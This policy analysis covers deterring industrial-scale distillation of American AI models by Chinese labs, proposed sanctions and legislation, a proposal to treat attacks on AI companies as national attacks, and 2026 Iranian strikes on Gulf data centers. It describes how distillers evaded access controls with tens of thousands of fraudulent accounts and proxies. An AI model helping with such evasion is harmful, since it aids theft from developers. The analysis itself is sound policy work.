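An insider is easier to punish than an outsider. In March 2024 federal agents arrested Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer living in California, on charges of stealing the company's AI secrets while working with Chinese firms. An employee in the United States risks prison, but whoever recruits the employee risks much less.

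Distilling a model gives the copier less than stealing its weights would. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But the copier is usually a company that needs chips, customers and investors, so it has more to lose than a spy. Penalties probably suit distillation better than the other two, and most of the public evidence concerns distillation.

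### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, three American developers reported attempts to copy their models. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions and collect answers in bulk. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the most detailed account, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to SQ Magazine, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

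Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used intermediaries that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the copiers' questions with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it within hours.

Anthropic could still work out who was behind the accounts. It identified Moonshot partly from request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. It detected MiniMax while the distillation was still under way, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Distillers are easier to notice than hackers because every question passes through the developer's own systems. The three companies did not immediately respond to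 Reuters, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*.

A larger campaign soon followed. Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. Over the six-week campaign, that averages about 27 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could easily have that many, so the average account would not have stood out.

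In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. He gave no details of how the government knew (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The same month, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their testimony is a reason to doubt that q is high for any of the three kinds of theft.

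The NSA, CISA and FBI made the fullest official accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies from February. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

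The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September of that year. This discrepancy does not undermine the general finding, which agrees with what the companies reported separately, but it matters if officials want to base sanctions on such a list.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the allegations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

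### What each penalty changes

The options range from ordinary trade restrictions to a White House memorandum known as NSTM-4 and a House bill on model theft.

| Measure | Effect on the attack condition | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklisting | Raises L; may lower G by limiting chips | Panel approved listing DeepSeek; administration held off |
| Blocking sanctions | Raise L; may lower G by closing markets | Proposed |
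| Criminal charges | Raise L for individuals | Proposed for distillation |
| Diplomatic warnings | Raise q if the target believes them | In use |
| NSTM-4 | Lowers p; could raise q later | Issued in April |
| Model theft bill | Raises q | Approved by a House committee |

### Trade blacklisting

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends, as a first step, adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Sellers need a license to supply a listed company with goods and technology covered by American export rules, and the department can refuse applications by default. To list a company, officials need only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

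Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The evidence was good enough for the panel, so politics, rather than attribution, kept q low.

The US government is willing to use the Entity List. In November it added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The rule did not allege that any diversion had taken place, and none of the seven was listed for copying models.

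The threat of blacklisting also has less force against a company that is already on the list. The Commerce Department listed Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernize the Chinese military. By mid-2026, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the company had distilled billions of tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-5.5. The listing was not for distillation, so this case is an imperfect test of whether blacklisting deters it. Listed companies have also got around the restrictions by setting up new subsidiaries within weeks or renting computing power abroad.

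The Commerce Department targeted the second of these with a rule, effective November 19, that requires licenses for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centers. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

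If Moonshot is right, computing power is the most valuable thing the United States can threaten to withhold. But the November rule is a poor deterrent to copying. It restricts Chinese companies whether or not they distill, so a company gains nothing by stopping. A shortage of chips may even make copying more attractive, since copying takes less computing than original research. The department could fix this by granting licenses to companies that stop, but it would need a way to check that they had.

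### Blocking sanctions and criminal charges

Blocking sanctions freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the company. Just Security proposes a new presidential order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for sanctions. The president would first bar American cloud providers from supplying the blacklisted labs with computing power for training, and would sanction the executives, engineers and account brokers involved. The president would impose full blocking sanctions on the labs only if they kept stealing or copying models, and could then also sanction foreign cloud companies that served them.

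The gradual approach is sensible because a threat works only while the target can still avoid it. The proposal therefore calls for clear conditions under which Washington would ease the pressure, such as a verifiable end to the campaigns. L would vary widely between companies, though. Alibaba has a large international business to protect, while a startup with few foreign assets would mostly worry about its suppliers. Alibaba is already contesting its designation as a "Chinese military company," according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

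China can respond to sanctions by harming the US economy. Its strongest response would probably be to restrict exports of critical minerals, since the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths. The prospect of retaliation lowers q, because a government is less likely to punish someone if it expects to be harmed in return. It does not directly reduce L.

Criminal charges fit the fraudulent accounts reasonably well, because prosecutors could argue that using false credentials to get past access restrictions is unauthorized access to a computer. A charge of stealing trade secrets would be harder to sustain, because it is unsettled whether the answers a company sells to its users can be its secrets. The same uncertainty applies to the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, a sanctions law that IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends considering. Defendants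 in China are unlikely to stand trial on either charge, as with the five officers indicted in 2014.

### Warnings and NSTM-4

In NSTM-4, a memorandum sent to the heads of federal departments on April 23, 2026, Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. He mostly promised help for the victims, including intelligence about the campaigns and best practices for countering them. On punishment, he committed the government only to looking at new steps to hold foreign actors accountable (Defense One, 2026). The memorandum mainly lowers p, and it raises q only if it leads a copier to expect action.

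The memorandum apparently did not deter Alibaba. The company's alleged campaign lasted six weeks and ended in June, so nearly all of it must have taken place after the memorandum. One case is not enough to tell how many other companies held back, but this campaign was larger than the three February ones combined, which gives little reason to think that warnings work.

Timing may be part of the explanation. The memorandum came out three weeks before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to The Next Web, and the September advisory also came shortly before planned talks. An accusation just before talks can give negotiators something to trade, but it can also suggest that Washington cares more about the talks than about the copying. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking followed a threat of sanctions that Beijing seems to have believed, and the 2026 warnings have lacked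 a similarly credible threat.

### The model theft bill

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43-0 a week later, and in June Huizenga offered the text as an amendment to a larger bill. It was still pending in late July. A bipartisan group of four senators introduced a counterpart, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on August 5, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee.

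The House bill, as introduced, would require the State Department and other agencies to determine, within 180 days of enactment, which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" or sold fraudulent accounts for them. The State Department would publish a list of the attackers. Within 210 days, the committee that manages the Entity List would have to vote on blacklisting offenders. The president could also choose to impose blocking sanctions.

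The compulsory vote is the most useful part for deterrence. It would not guarantee a listing, but officials could no longer leave a case undecided. However, the drafting weakens the vote by limiting it to attacks that occur after the agencies complete their first assessment. If they took the full 180 days, the vote would cover only 30 days of new conduct by the deadline. Excluding old campaigns does at least give every company a reason to stop.

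The bill also covers less than its name suggests. Its definition of an attack depends on querying a model, so it does not seem to cover a hacker who copies the weights. Existing law would still govern that crime.

### A rival that pays for access

A company in a country that OpenAI serves could open an account in its own name, pay the listed price and train a competing model on the answers. This would break its contract with OpenAI, but it would not involve hacking or lying about who it is.

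Under the House bill this could still count as an attack, because the definition includes any breach of terms that specifically prohibit such training. The bill would also make the company an "entity of concern" whichever foreign country it was based in, so a French startup could face American sanctions. The bill applies only to foreigners, so an American startup could not be sanctioned under it for doing the same thing.

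The Center for Data Innovation (2026) generally supports the bill but objects that this definition is too broad. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a developer could extend the reach of a federal sanctions law by editing its website. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reported a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This seems a better test. The actual campaigns would mostly still meet it, because the Chinese companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and used proxies to evade the ban on their region. A buyer who broke the terms without fraud would face a closed account or a lawsuit, as customers who break a contract normally do.

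Just Security bases its case on the risk that copied abilities will reach the Chinese military. That could happen whether or not the copier paid, so one could argue that payment is irrelevant to national security. But if the danger is the Chinese military gaining these abilities, the natural remedy is a rule about who may buy access, which the government would write and could apply to every developer.

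American developers trained their own models on material from the internet, often without permission and sometimes perhaps against websites' terms, so critics can call penalties for copying those models hypocritical. Defenders of penalties answer that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fake accounts. That is a real difference, but it doesn't apply to a paying customer that copies a model under its own name, so the criticism is harder to dismiss in that case.

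### Uncertain gains and late penalties

Outsiders cannot easily measure how much a Chinese lab gains by distilling, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were under 1 percent of the February total, but DeepSeek reportedly used some of them to have Claude grade the work of DeepSeek's own model, and those grades may be more useful than ordinary answers.

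This makes it difficult to choose a penalty. Suppose p is 0.9, c is 10 and q is 0.5. Any L above 16 deters the copier if G is 20, but L has to exceed 340 if G is 200. Officials who cannot tell these cases apart may impose a fine that the copier treats as a business expense, or start a trade dispute over a small gain. Some evidence suggests that the gain is substantial. One of the sources in The Business Times said that better safeguards against distillation were partly why Z.AI's next flagship model was late.

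That report also suggests that denial has so far done more than punishment. The NSA, CISA and FBI encourage developers to go further by subtly altering their models' answers to suspected copiers, which would lower G. Anthropic had already tried something similar with Fable 5, and apologized in June after users found out. Ferren argued in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that allies will not adopt a model whose developer can secretly make it worse.

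State direction is hard to prove, and the agencies claimed only that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, not that it ordered them. But neither the Entity List nor the House bill requires such proof. Proof would matter if the United States wanted to threaten force or to accuse Beijing of breaking the 2015 agreement, which covered theft that a government conducts or knowingly supports.

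The most serious objection is that penalties come too late. The agencies dated the first campaigns to late 2024 and named the six companies almost two years later. Moonshot promoted Kimi K3 as an open model, and once people have downloaded a model, sanctions on its maker will not remove the copies.

This objection is nearly decisive for stolen weights, because a thief may need to steal only once. Companies that distill models, however, have to keep copying new ones. MiniMax moved to the new Claude model within a day, which shows how quickly answers from older models lose their value. A penalty imposed this year can therefore still hurt a company that expects to copy next year's models. But the government would have to impose it within months, and in the DeepSeek case it approved a penalty and then waited to impose it.

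### What remains of the division of labor

Parts 1 to 4 remain largely unchanged. Developers still defend their own models, the government shares information with them, and only the state can impose penalties. Companies supplied much of the evidence against the Chinese labs, but they also named them months before the government did.

Part 6 also carries over, since every proposed punishment is a charge, a sanction or a trade restriction. The House bill extends those tools to conduct that may be only a breach of contract. The bill departs most from part 5, under which the state judges each incident by its effects and promises no particular response. It instead defines the offense by the copier's method and requires officials to vote by a fixed date, though they can vote no.

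## Declaring an attack on an AI company an attack on the nation

Sanctions and criminal charges are unlikely to stop a government willing to attack a data center with drones. Emily Harding of CSIS proposed threatening military force instead in *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, which CSIS published in March 2026. Iranian drones had recently damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, and a news outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards had just published a list of 29 sites that Iran planned to strike, all belonging to American companies.

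### What Harding proposes

Harding wants the US government to announce that it will treat an attack on the assets of "critical U.S. companies" as an attack on the United States. The government would not name the companies. She argues that this ambiguity would extend protection broadly without limiting the government's options. She says the government should answer the first attack that tests the policy with "decisive force" to send a clear message.

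To support this policy, she proposes giving companies priority access to intelligence, because they report that what they receive now is often thin, inconsistent or late. The government would also look for gaps in companies' insurance against acts of war, and could act as a backup insurer if it found any.

Harding's proposal applies extended deterrence to companies instead of allies. The United States normally makes clear which allies it protects and leaves open how it would respond to an attack on them. Harding would instead leave open which companies are protected and be fairly definite about the response.

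The proposal covers technology companies in general. The sites on the Iranian list belonged to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. Of these, only Google is among the leading AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI rent computing power from some of the others, so the declaration would protect some of the machines they use, though it is less clear that it would protect their models.

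No known official American policy promises to treat an attack on an AI developer as an attack on the country. The White House cyber strategy of March 2026 puts adversaries "on notice" and criticizes earlier administrations for "ambiguous strategies," but it does not equate an attack on a company with an attack on the nation. Iran later threatened to act against American technology companies in the Middle East from April 1. An anonymous White House official replied that the military was prepared to "curtail any attacks" and cited a 90 percent drop in Iranian missile and drone attacks, according to a Reuters report carried by Polskie Radio (2026). The official's point was that attacks would fail, which is deterrence by denial, and the official threatened no particular punishment for hitting a company.

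### Whether companies need this protection

Harding's argument depends on four premises: companies cannot defend themselves against missiles, losing them would harm the nation, warning attackers in advance would change their decision, and leaving it unclear who is covered extends protection more widely without any downside.

The first premise is true. Technology companies have no air defenses, and an attacker can take a data center fully offline by knocking out some of its cooling units, without hitting the servers, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Fortune (2026). Companies can reinforce buildings, put them underground or jam drones, but these measures are costly and may not reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

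However, this argument supports government help of any kind. The United States or the host country could put air defenses around a data center, which a former White House official told the Guardian might be necessary in the Gulf. Companies could also build more of their data centers at home. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects a location inside the United States or China to give some protection against all but the most aggressive attacks.

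The second premise is true of some sites. The failure of an Amazon data center in Virginia in October 2025 disrupted banking, logistics and government operations, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025). The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions could threaten vital national functions as federal agencies come to rely on AI. But most of the Amazon customers affected in the Gulf had been able to resume operations in other regions by September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The Lowy Institute also sees this flexibility as an advantage of the largest cloud companies. A government loses that advantage if it has tied its classified systems so closely to a commercial site that it cannot move them during an attack.

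AI developers can replace a site that answers customers' questions more easily than one that trains new models, because training needs a very large number of chips in one place. Most of those chips are outside dangerous regions. The United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Losing one rented site in the Gulf would be expensive for its users but probably not a national disaster. The premise is therefore a better argument for protecting a short list of sites than for protecting AI companies broadly.

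### Whether a warning would change an attacker's choice

Military retaliation can hurt an attacker far more than sanctions can. Suppose a strike on an undefended data center has p = 0.9, G = 100 and c = 10. The attack is worthwhile unless qL exceeds 80, so a sanction with L = 60 won't deter it even if the sanction is certain. If military retaliation has L = 1,000, q only has to exceed 0.08, so a threat of force can deter an attacker who thinks it is probably a bluff.

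That is the best argument for Harding's declaration, and it applies to a country that is at peace with the United States and considering a single strike. In March, however, the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, and they might have continued even if it had held back. If Iran had expected further heavy strikes with a probability of 0.95 after hitting data centers and 0.90 otherwise, the declaration would have added only 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 to the harm Iran expected from attacking, less than the 80 needed.

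The closest thing to a test of such a declaration is a recent American promise to Qatar. In an executive order of September 2025, President Trump declared that the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. Less than six months later, the Iranian list included American companies' sites in Qatar. The order did not stop Iran from threatening these sites, although a threat is different from an attack and the war makes this an imperfect test.

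A declaration could even raise G, because an enemy that wants to hurt the United States may find a data center more attractive as a target once Washington has called it part of the nation. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that in late November the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council threatened US-linked data centers in the Middle East if the White House ordered new strikes. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he told CNN. Iran was using the data centers as hostages to deter the United States, and Harding's declaration would confirm their value.

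### Ambiguity about who is covered

If the list is unpublished, an attacker has to estimate how likely it is that the target is covered and that the United States would fight for it. If the attacker is sure to be identified, the chance of punishment is the product of these two probabilities. The table uses the same figures as before, so q has to exceed 0.08 to deter an attack.

| Attacker's estimate that the US would fight for a covered company | q if the company is named | q if it has an even chance of being covered | q if it has a one-in-five chance |
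|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 (deterred) | 0.15 (deterred) | 0.06 (not deterred) |
| 0.1 | 0.10 (deterred) | 0.05 (not deterred) | 0.02 (not deterred) |

Harding is right in the first row, where the threat is strong, because ambiguity protects companies that a short list would have left out. In the second row, the threat is weak, and ambiguity can expose companies that a published list would have protected. A promise to fight for a company is probably a weak threat, for the reasons given in the comparison with allies.

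Ambiguity also makes it harder to build a reputation for responding to attacks. If the United States does not respond to an attack on a mid-sized cloud company, other countries cannot tell whether the company was never covered or Washington backed down. Harding would presumably count this as useful room for maneuver, but an attacker could exploit it by starting with obscure companies and moving on to more prominent ones.

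Companies would also not know whether they were covered, which would make it harder to decide where to build and how much insurance to buy. The term "critical" could cover many of them. ARI, an advocacy group, counts data centers, chip designers, chip factories and the platforms that deliver models to users as part of the AI sector, and treats energy and water as separate sectors on which AI depends. The government could avoid some of these problems by publishing its criteria and privately notifying the companies it covers.

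### Promises to allies and promises to companies

The North Atlantic Treaty is the best-known promise to treat an attack on someone else as an attack on oneself. It defines the territory it covers, but commits each member only to "such action as it deems necessary." Even so, the promise is believable because the U.S. Senate approved the treaty, the members constantly consult and plan together, and American troops in Europe would be among the first casualties of an invasion. The allies also promise to defend the United States in return.

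Harding's declaration would have none of this support. The next president could drop it, and a company can sell a data center or refuse military work whenever it likes. The government also sometimes openly clashes with the companies it would be protecting. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) points out that in 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation historically reserved for adversaries. A foreign government could reasonably doubt that the United States would go to war for a company that the US military treats as a risk.

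The United States has made a credible promise to defend commercial property before. In 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, it put Kuwaiti oil tankers under the American flag and escorted them through the Gulf with warships. That October, a missile hit one of the tankers, the *Sea Isle City*. Washington blamed Iran and attacked an Iranian oil complex three days later. The promise was credible because the United States had spent money and risked sailors' lives to keep it, but it did not prevent every attack, and six months later a mine nearly sank an American frigate.

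In a modern equivalent, Congress could first authorize the policy by statute so that it did not depend on one president. Covered companies would have a permanent channel for consulting the government in a crisis. Stationing American air defense crews at the most important sites would lower p and also put American lives at stake, much as the troops in Berlin did. Even this might not be enough in wartime. Iranian drones damaged a data center in Bahrain even though the country hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet.

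The government could also run its own work at a site. This is one of the best ways to make its promise believable, because it would give the government a direct stake in the site's survival, but it can also make the site a lawful target. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data center becomes a military objective if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough, because the particular building has to serve the military or be about to.

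### When an attack on a company is an armed attack

A president can announce what the United States will regard as an attack on itself, but the announcement does not make a military response lawful. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter permits self-defense if an armed attack occurs against a member state. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. The United States rejects this distinction and has long maintained that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense.

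The law is simplest for an attack on American soil. A missile strike on a private laboratory in Texas is an attack on the United States, whoever owns the laboratory. An attack on an American company's site abroad is first an attack on the host country. Just Security's analysis concludes that Iran's bombardment, including the strikes on Amazon's sites, began an armed conflict between Iran and both the UAE and Bahrain. The United States can lawfully use force to help defend a host country that has suffered an armed attack, without any declaration about Amazon, but only if the host asks for help.

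American ownership is a much weaker basis for self-defense. In the International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), Iran sued over the American attacks on its oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, and the United States argued that it had acted in self-defense after a series of Iranian attacks on shipping. The court disagreed, holding that the ship *Texaco Caribbean*, whoever owned it, was not flying the American flag, so an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States. The *Sea Isle City* did fly the flag, but the court found that the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for the attack on it. The court also noted that the missile, allegedly fired from more than 100 kilometers away, could not have been aimed at that particular ship.

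A data center has no flag, so by this reasoning an attack on an American company's building in the UAE would not count as an attack on the United States. The attacker's aim could also matter. According to Just Security, the drone in Bahrain landed near the Amazon site, and it was unclear whether it had narrowly missed the site or had been meant for something else.

The ruling is contested. *The Oil Platforms Case*, a scholarly article about it, concludes that the court dealt inadequately with the law of self-defense. The 2005 version of the Pentagon's standing rules of engagement also includes American commercial assets in national self-defense "in certain circumstances." Washington therefore already claims the power that Harding wants it to use, and her declaration would be a promise to use it.

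Under the effects test for cyberattacks, an operation that burns out thousands of chips or shuts down a hospital could qualify as an armed attack, but copying a file would not, however valuable the file is.

### Five hard cases

Model weights are among an AI company's most valuable assets, and Harding wants deterrence to protect data as well as life and health. If a foreign intelligence service copied an American developer's weights, her declaration, read literally, would require decisive force against the thief. But the theft is not an armed attack, and no president is likely to bomb a country over it, as the thief knows. The declaration should exclude theft. If it did, it would do nothing about the most familiar threat to AI developers.

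In the second case, a saboteur secretly alters the data for a training run, and the developer spends several months and $500 million on a model that does not work properly. The declaration would again require force, because the target is a company's asset. But the developer may at first mistake the sabotage for an engineering failure, and it is unclear whether a ruined training run counts as an armed attack. The government would probably respond covertly, if at all. A covert response might punish the saboteur, but other countries would not see it, so it would not send the clear message that Harding wants. If the faulty model later killed people, the government could respond to the deaths, but it could do that without a declaration.

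A drone strike on a leased data center in an allied country fits the proposal best. The damage is visible, and the government can usually work out who launched the drones. Some of the assets are clearly American, even if the American developer rents its servers from an American cloud company and a local firm owns the building. The declaration would require decisive force even if nobody died and the host country wanted to calm the situation. That could put the United States at odds with an ally whose request for help is its best legal justification for using force, and whose bases its aircraft might need.

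US defense treaties already cover the territory of Germany and Japan. Harding's declaration would add most in countries such as the UAE that have no defense treaty with the United States. Brookings warns that concentrating AI training abroad could lead to additional American security commitments. The declaration would make such a commitment in advance, for sites that companies choose.

In the fourth case, a criminal gang in Russia locks a developer's servers and wipes the backups. The Russian government did not order the attack, but it will not arrest anyone. Declaring this an attack on the nation does not settle whom to punish. Using force against the gang would mean striking a nuclear-armed country. Under the Nicaragua judgment, a state is responsible for an armed attack by a group if it sent the group or was substantially involved in the attack, and sheltering criminals falls short of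 that. The United States went to war with Afghanistan's Taliban government for sheltering al-Qaeda, but that was after al-Qaeda had killed nearly 3,000 people. The realistic responses to wiped servers are sanctions, criminal charges and the August 2026 program for disrupting criminal groups.

If an enemy missile destroyed a French company's AI laboratory in Texas, Harding's declaration would not apply, because its wording covers only "U.S. companies." The United States would almost certainly respond anyway, because the attack would be on its territory. The declaration would cover Google DeepMind's offices in London, because an American company owns them, even though Britain would be the country under attack. In both cases, a policy based on where an attack occurs and how much harm it does would give more sensible answers than one based on ownership.

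### Backup insurance

Phillips-Robins and his colleagues at Carnegie explain that many traditional commercial insurance policies exclude armed conflict. They cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf became 19 times more expensive after the fighting began, reaching $5 million for $100 million of coverage. At that rate, insuring $10 billion of equipment would cost $500 million. Insurers also reduced how much they would cover.

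An uninsured company is unlikely to recover its losses from the attacker. Tech Policy Press cites an old ruling against a telegraph company that sought compensation from the United States for property destroyed in wartime. The tribunal held that a state does not have to compensate private owners for legitimate acts of war. The telegraph company's cables had carried official Spanish correspondence, much as commercial data centers now handle government work. Leeds Beckett University (2026) analyzed whether Amazon could instead seek compensation under investment treaties.

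The government has filled a similar gap before. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew from terrorism coverage, and Congress agreed to share their largest losses. A program for data centers could require companies to keep backups in another region and charge more for dangerous sites. Without such conditions, it would encourage companies to take risks at public expense.

Insurance affects deterrence only indirectly, because it does not threaten an attacker. If Iran's aim is to drive American companies out of the Gulf, insurance that helps them stay lowers G. It might also make retaliation a little more believable, because the Treasury would lose money whenever a covered site was damaged. Insurance is the most practical part of Harding's proposal, and the government could adopt it without the declaration.

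### Escalation, tied hands and private investment

Critics can object that a promise of decisive force could turn minor damage into a war. Harding would answer that a strong response to the first test makes later ones less likely. That is possible, but it assumes that the other side will back down. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Ukraine disabled three of the Russian company Yandex's data centers in October 2026 in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, and soon afterward hit another that was under construction. The exchange shows how easily retaliation can widen the list of targets.

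Other countries could adopt the same rule. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran. If China declared that an attack on Alibaba was an attack on China, an American cyber operation against the company could start a military crisis. The United States would have to decide whether it was willing to have other countries apply the rule to its own operations.

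The second objection is that the declaration would limit the government's choices. Harding replies that ambiguity about coverage leaves it free to decide. But she also promises decisive force in the first test, which takes away much of that freedom. The government could deny that an awkward incident was a test, but each denial would make the promise less believable. A promise of a serious response, with the form left open, would be easier to keep and closer to what the United States already promises its allies.

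Another complaint is that the public would be protecting private investments. Informationsstelle Militarisierung's *Tech* (2026), a short commentary by a German antimilitarist group, describes the plan as a military umbrella over the American technology industry's sites around the world. Companies choose the Gulf partly because energy is cheap and construction is fast there, and soldiers would bear some of the risk of that choice.

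Defenders can answer that navies have long protected privately owned merchant ships. Harding adds that companies may become less willing to support the military if it does not protect them. That risk is a good reason to protect the sites that do military work, or to pay companies more for doing it, but a weaker reason to protect everything a critical company owns.

### Which parts the declaration drops

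Harding's declaration would drop part 5 of the cyber division of labor, under which the state judges each incident by its effects and keeps its response open. The state would instead decide in advance that attacks on certain owners are attacks on the nation, and that it will answer the first one with force. Part 6, under which the state answers spying with charges and sanctions, would survive only if the government made clear that stealing a model is not an attack.

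The other parts would mostly remain. Companies would still secure their own systems, although backup insurance would move some of the cost of failure to the public. Part 2 would expand to give better intelligence to companies that want it. The state would still make accusations and retaliate, but it would need stronger evidence than before, because a mistaken accusation could now start a war.

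## The 2026 strikes on commercial data centers in the Gulf

Iran carried out the first documented deliberate military attack on a commercial data center on March 1, 2026, in the first days of its war with the United States and Israel. By late July, it had attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf in at least three rounds. These attacks offer more evidence than any other case about whether a government's threats can protect computing that a company owns. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attacks, so attribution was not a problem.

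### The first strikes

Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. AWS is the part of Amazon that rents computers to banks, other businesses and governments. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning.

Accounts of what happened at the Bahrain site differ. Amazon reported "a drone strike in close proximity," according to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. But Iran's Fars news agency said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the site deliberately, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). These accounts could all be true if a drone aimed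 at the building missed it. Iran also had a reason to present accidental damage as a deliberate hit. There is less doubt about Iran's intent in the UAE. RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the data centers there, because they are large targets and Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise.

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and firefighting caused water damage. AWS divides each region into at least three clusters of data centers, called availability zones, which are far enough apart that one accident should not disable two zones. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Three large Emirati banks, several payment and software companies and the ride-hailing platform Careem reported outages.

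Availability zones protect much better against accidents than against attacks. If each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail in the same month is about 0.03 percent. But a military that can hit one zone can usually hit another on the same night, so failures from an attack are not independent.

Amazon told its customers to move their work to other parts of the world, and most eventually did. In September the company acknowledged that some customer data in the UAE and Bahrain was permanently lost, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Iran Strikes On Amazon Data Centers Caused Permanent Loss of Customer Data* (2026). The company could not restore anything that customers had kept only in one particular UAE zone, according to an AWS notice reproduced by StatusGator.

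### Iran's changing reasons

Fars said the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The US military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, as Kahn notes. But *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found no public information that could establish whether these three sites were contributing to military operations.

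On March 11 the Tasnim news agency, which has links to the Guards, published its list of 29 American companies' sites, which included offices as well as data centers. The Intercept reports that Tasnim labeled them "Enemy Technology Infrastructure." Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft's facilities, but Microsoft denied any hits or outages.

Iran's own data centers reportedly came under attack too, including a bank's data center in Tehran. These reports weaken any American argument that data centers are off limits, although they do not make Iran's strikes lawful.

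| 2026 | What Iran hit | Iran's stated reason | Evidence of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
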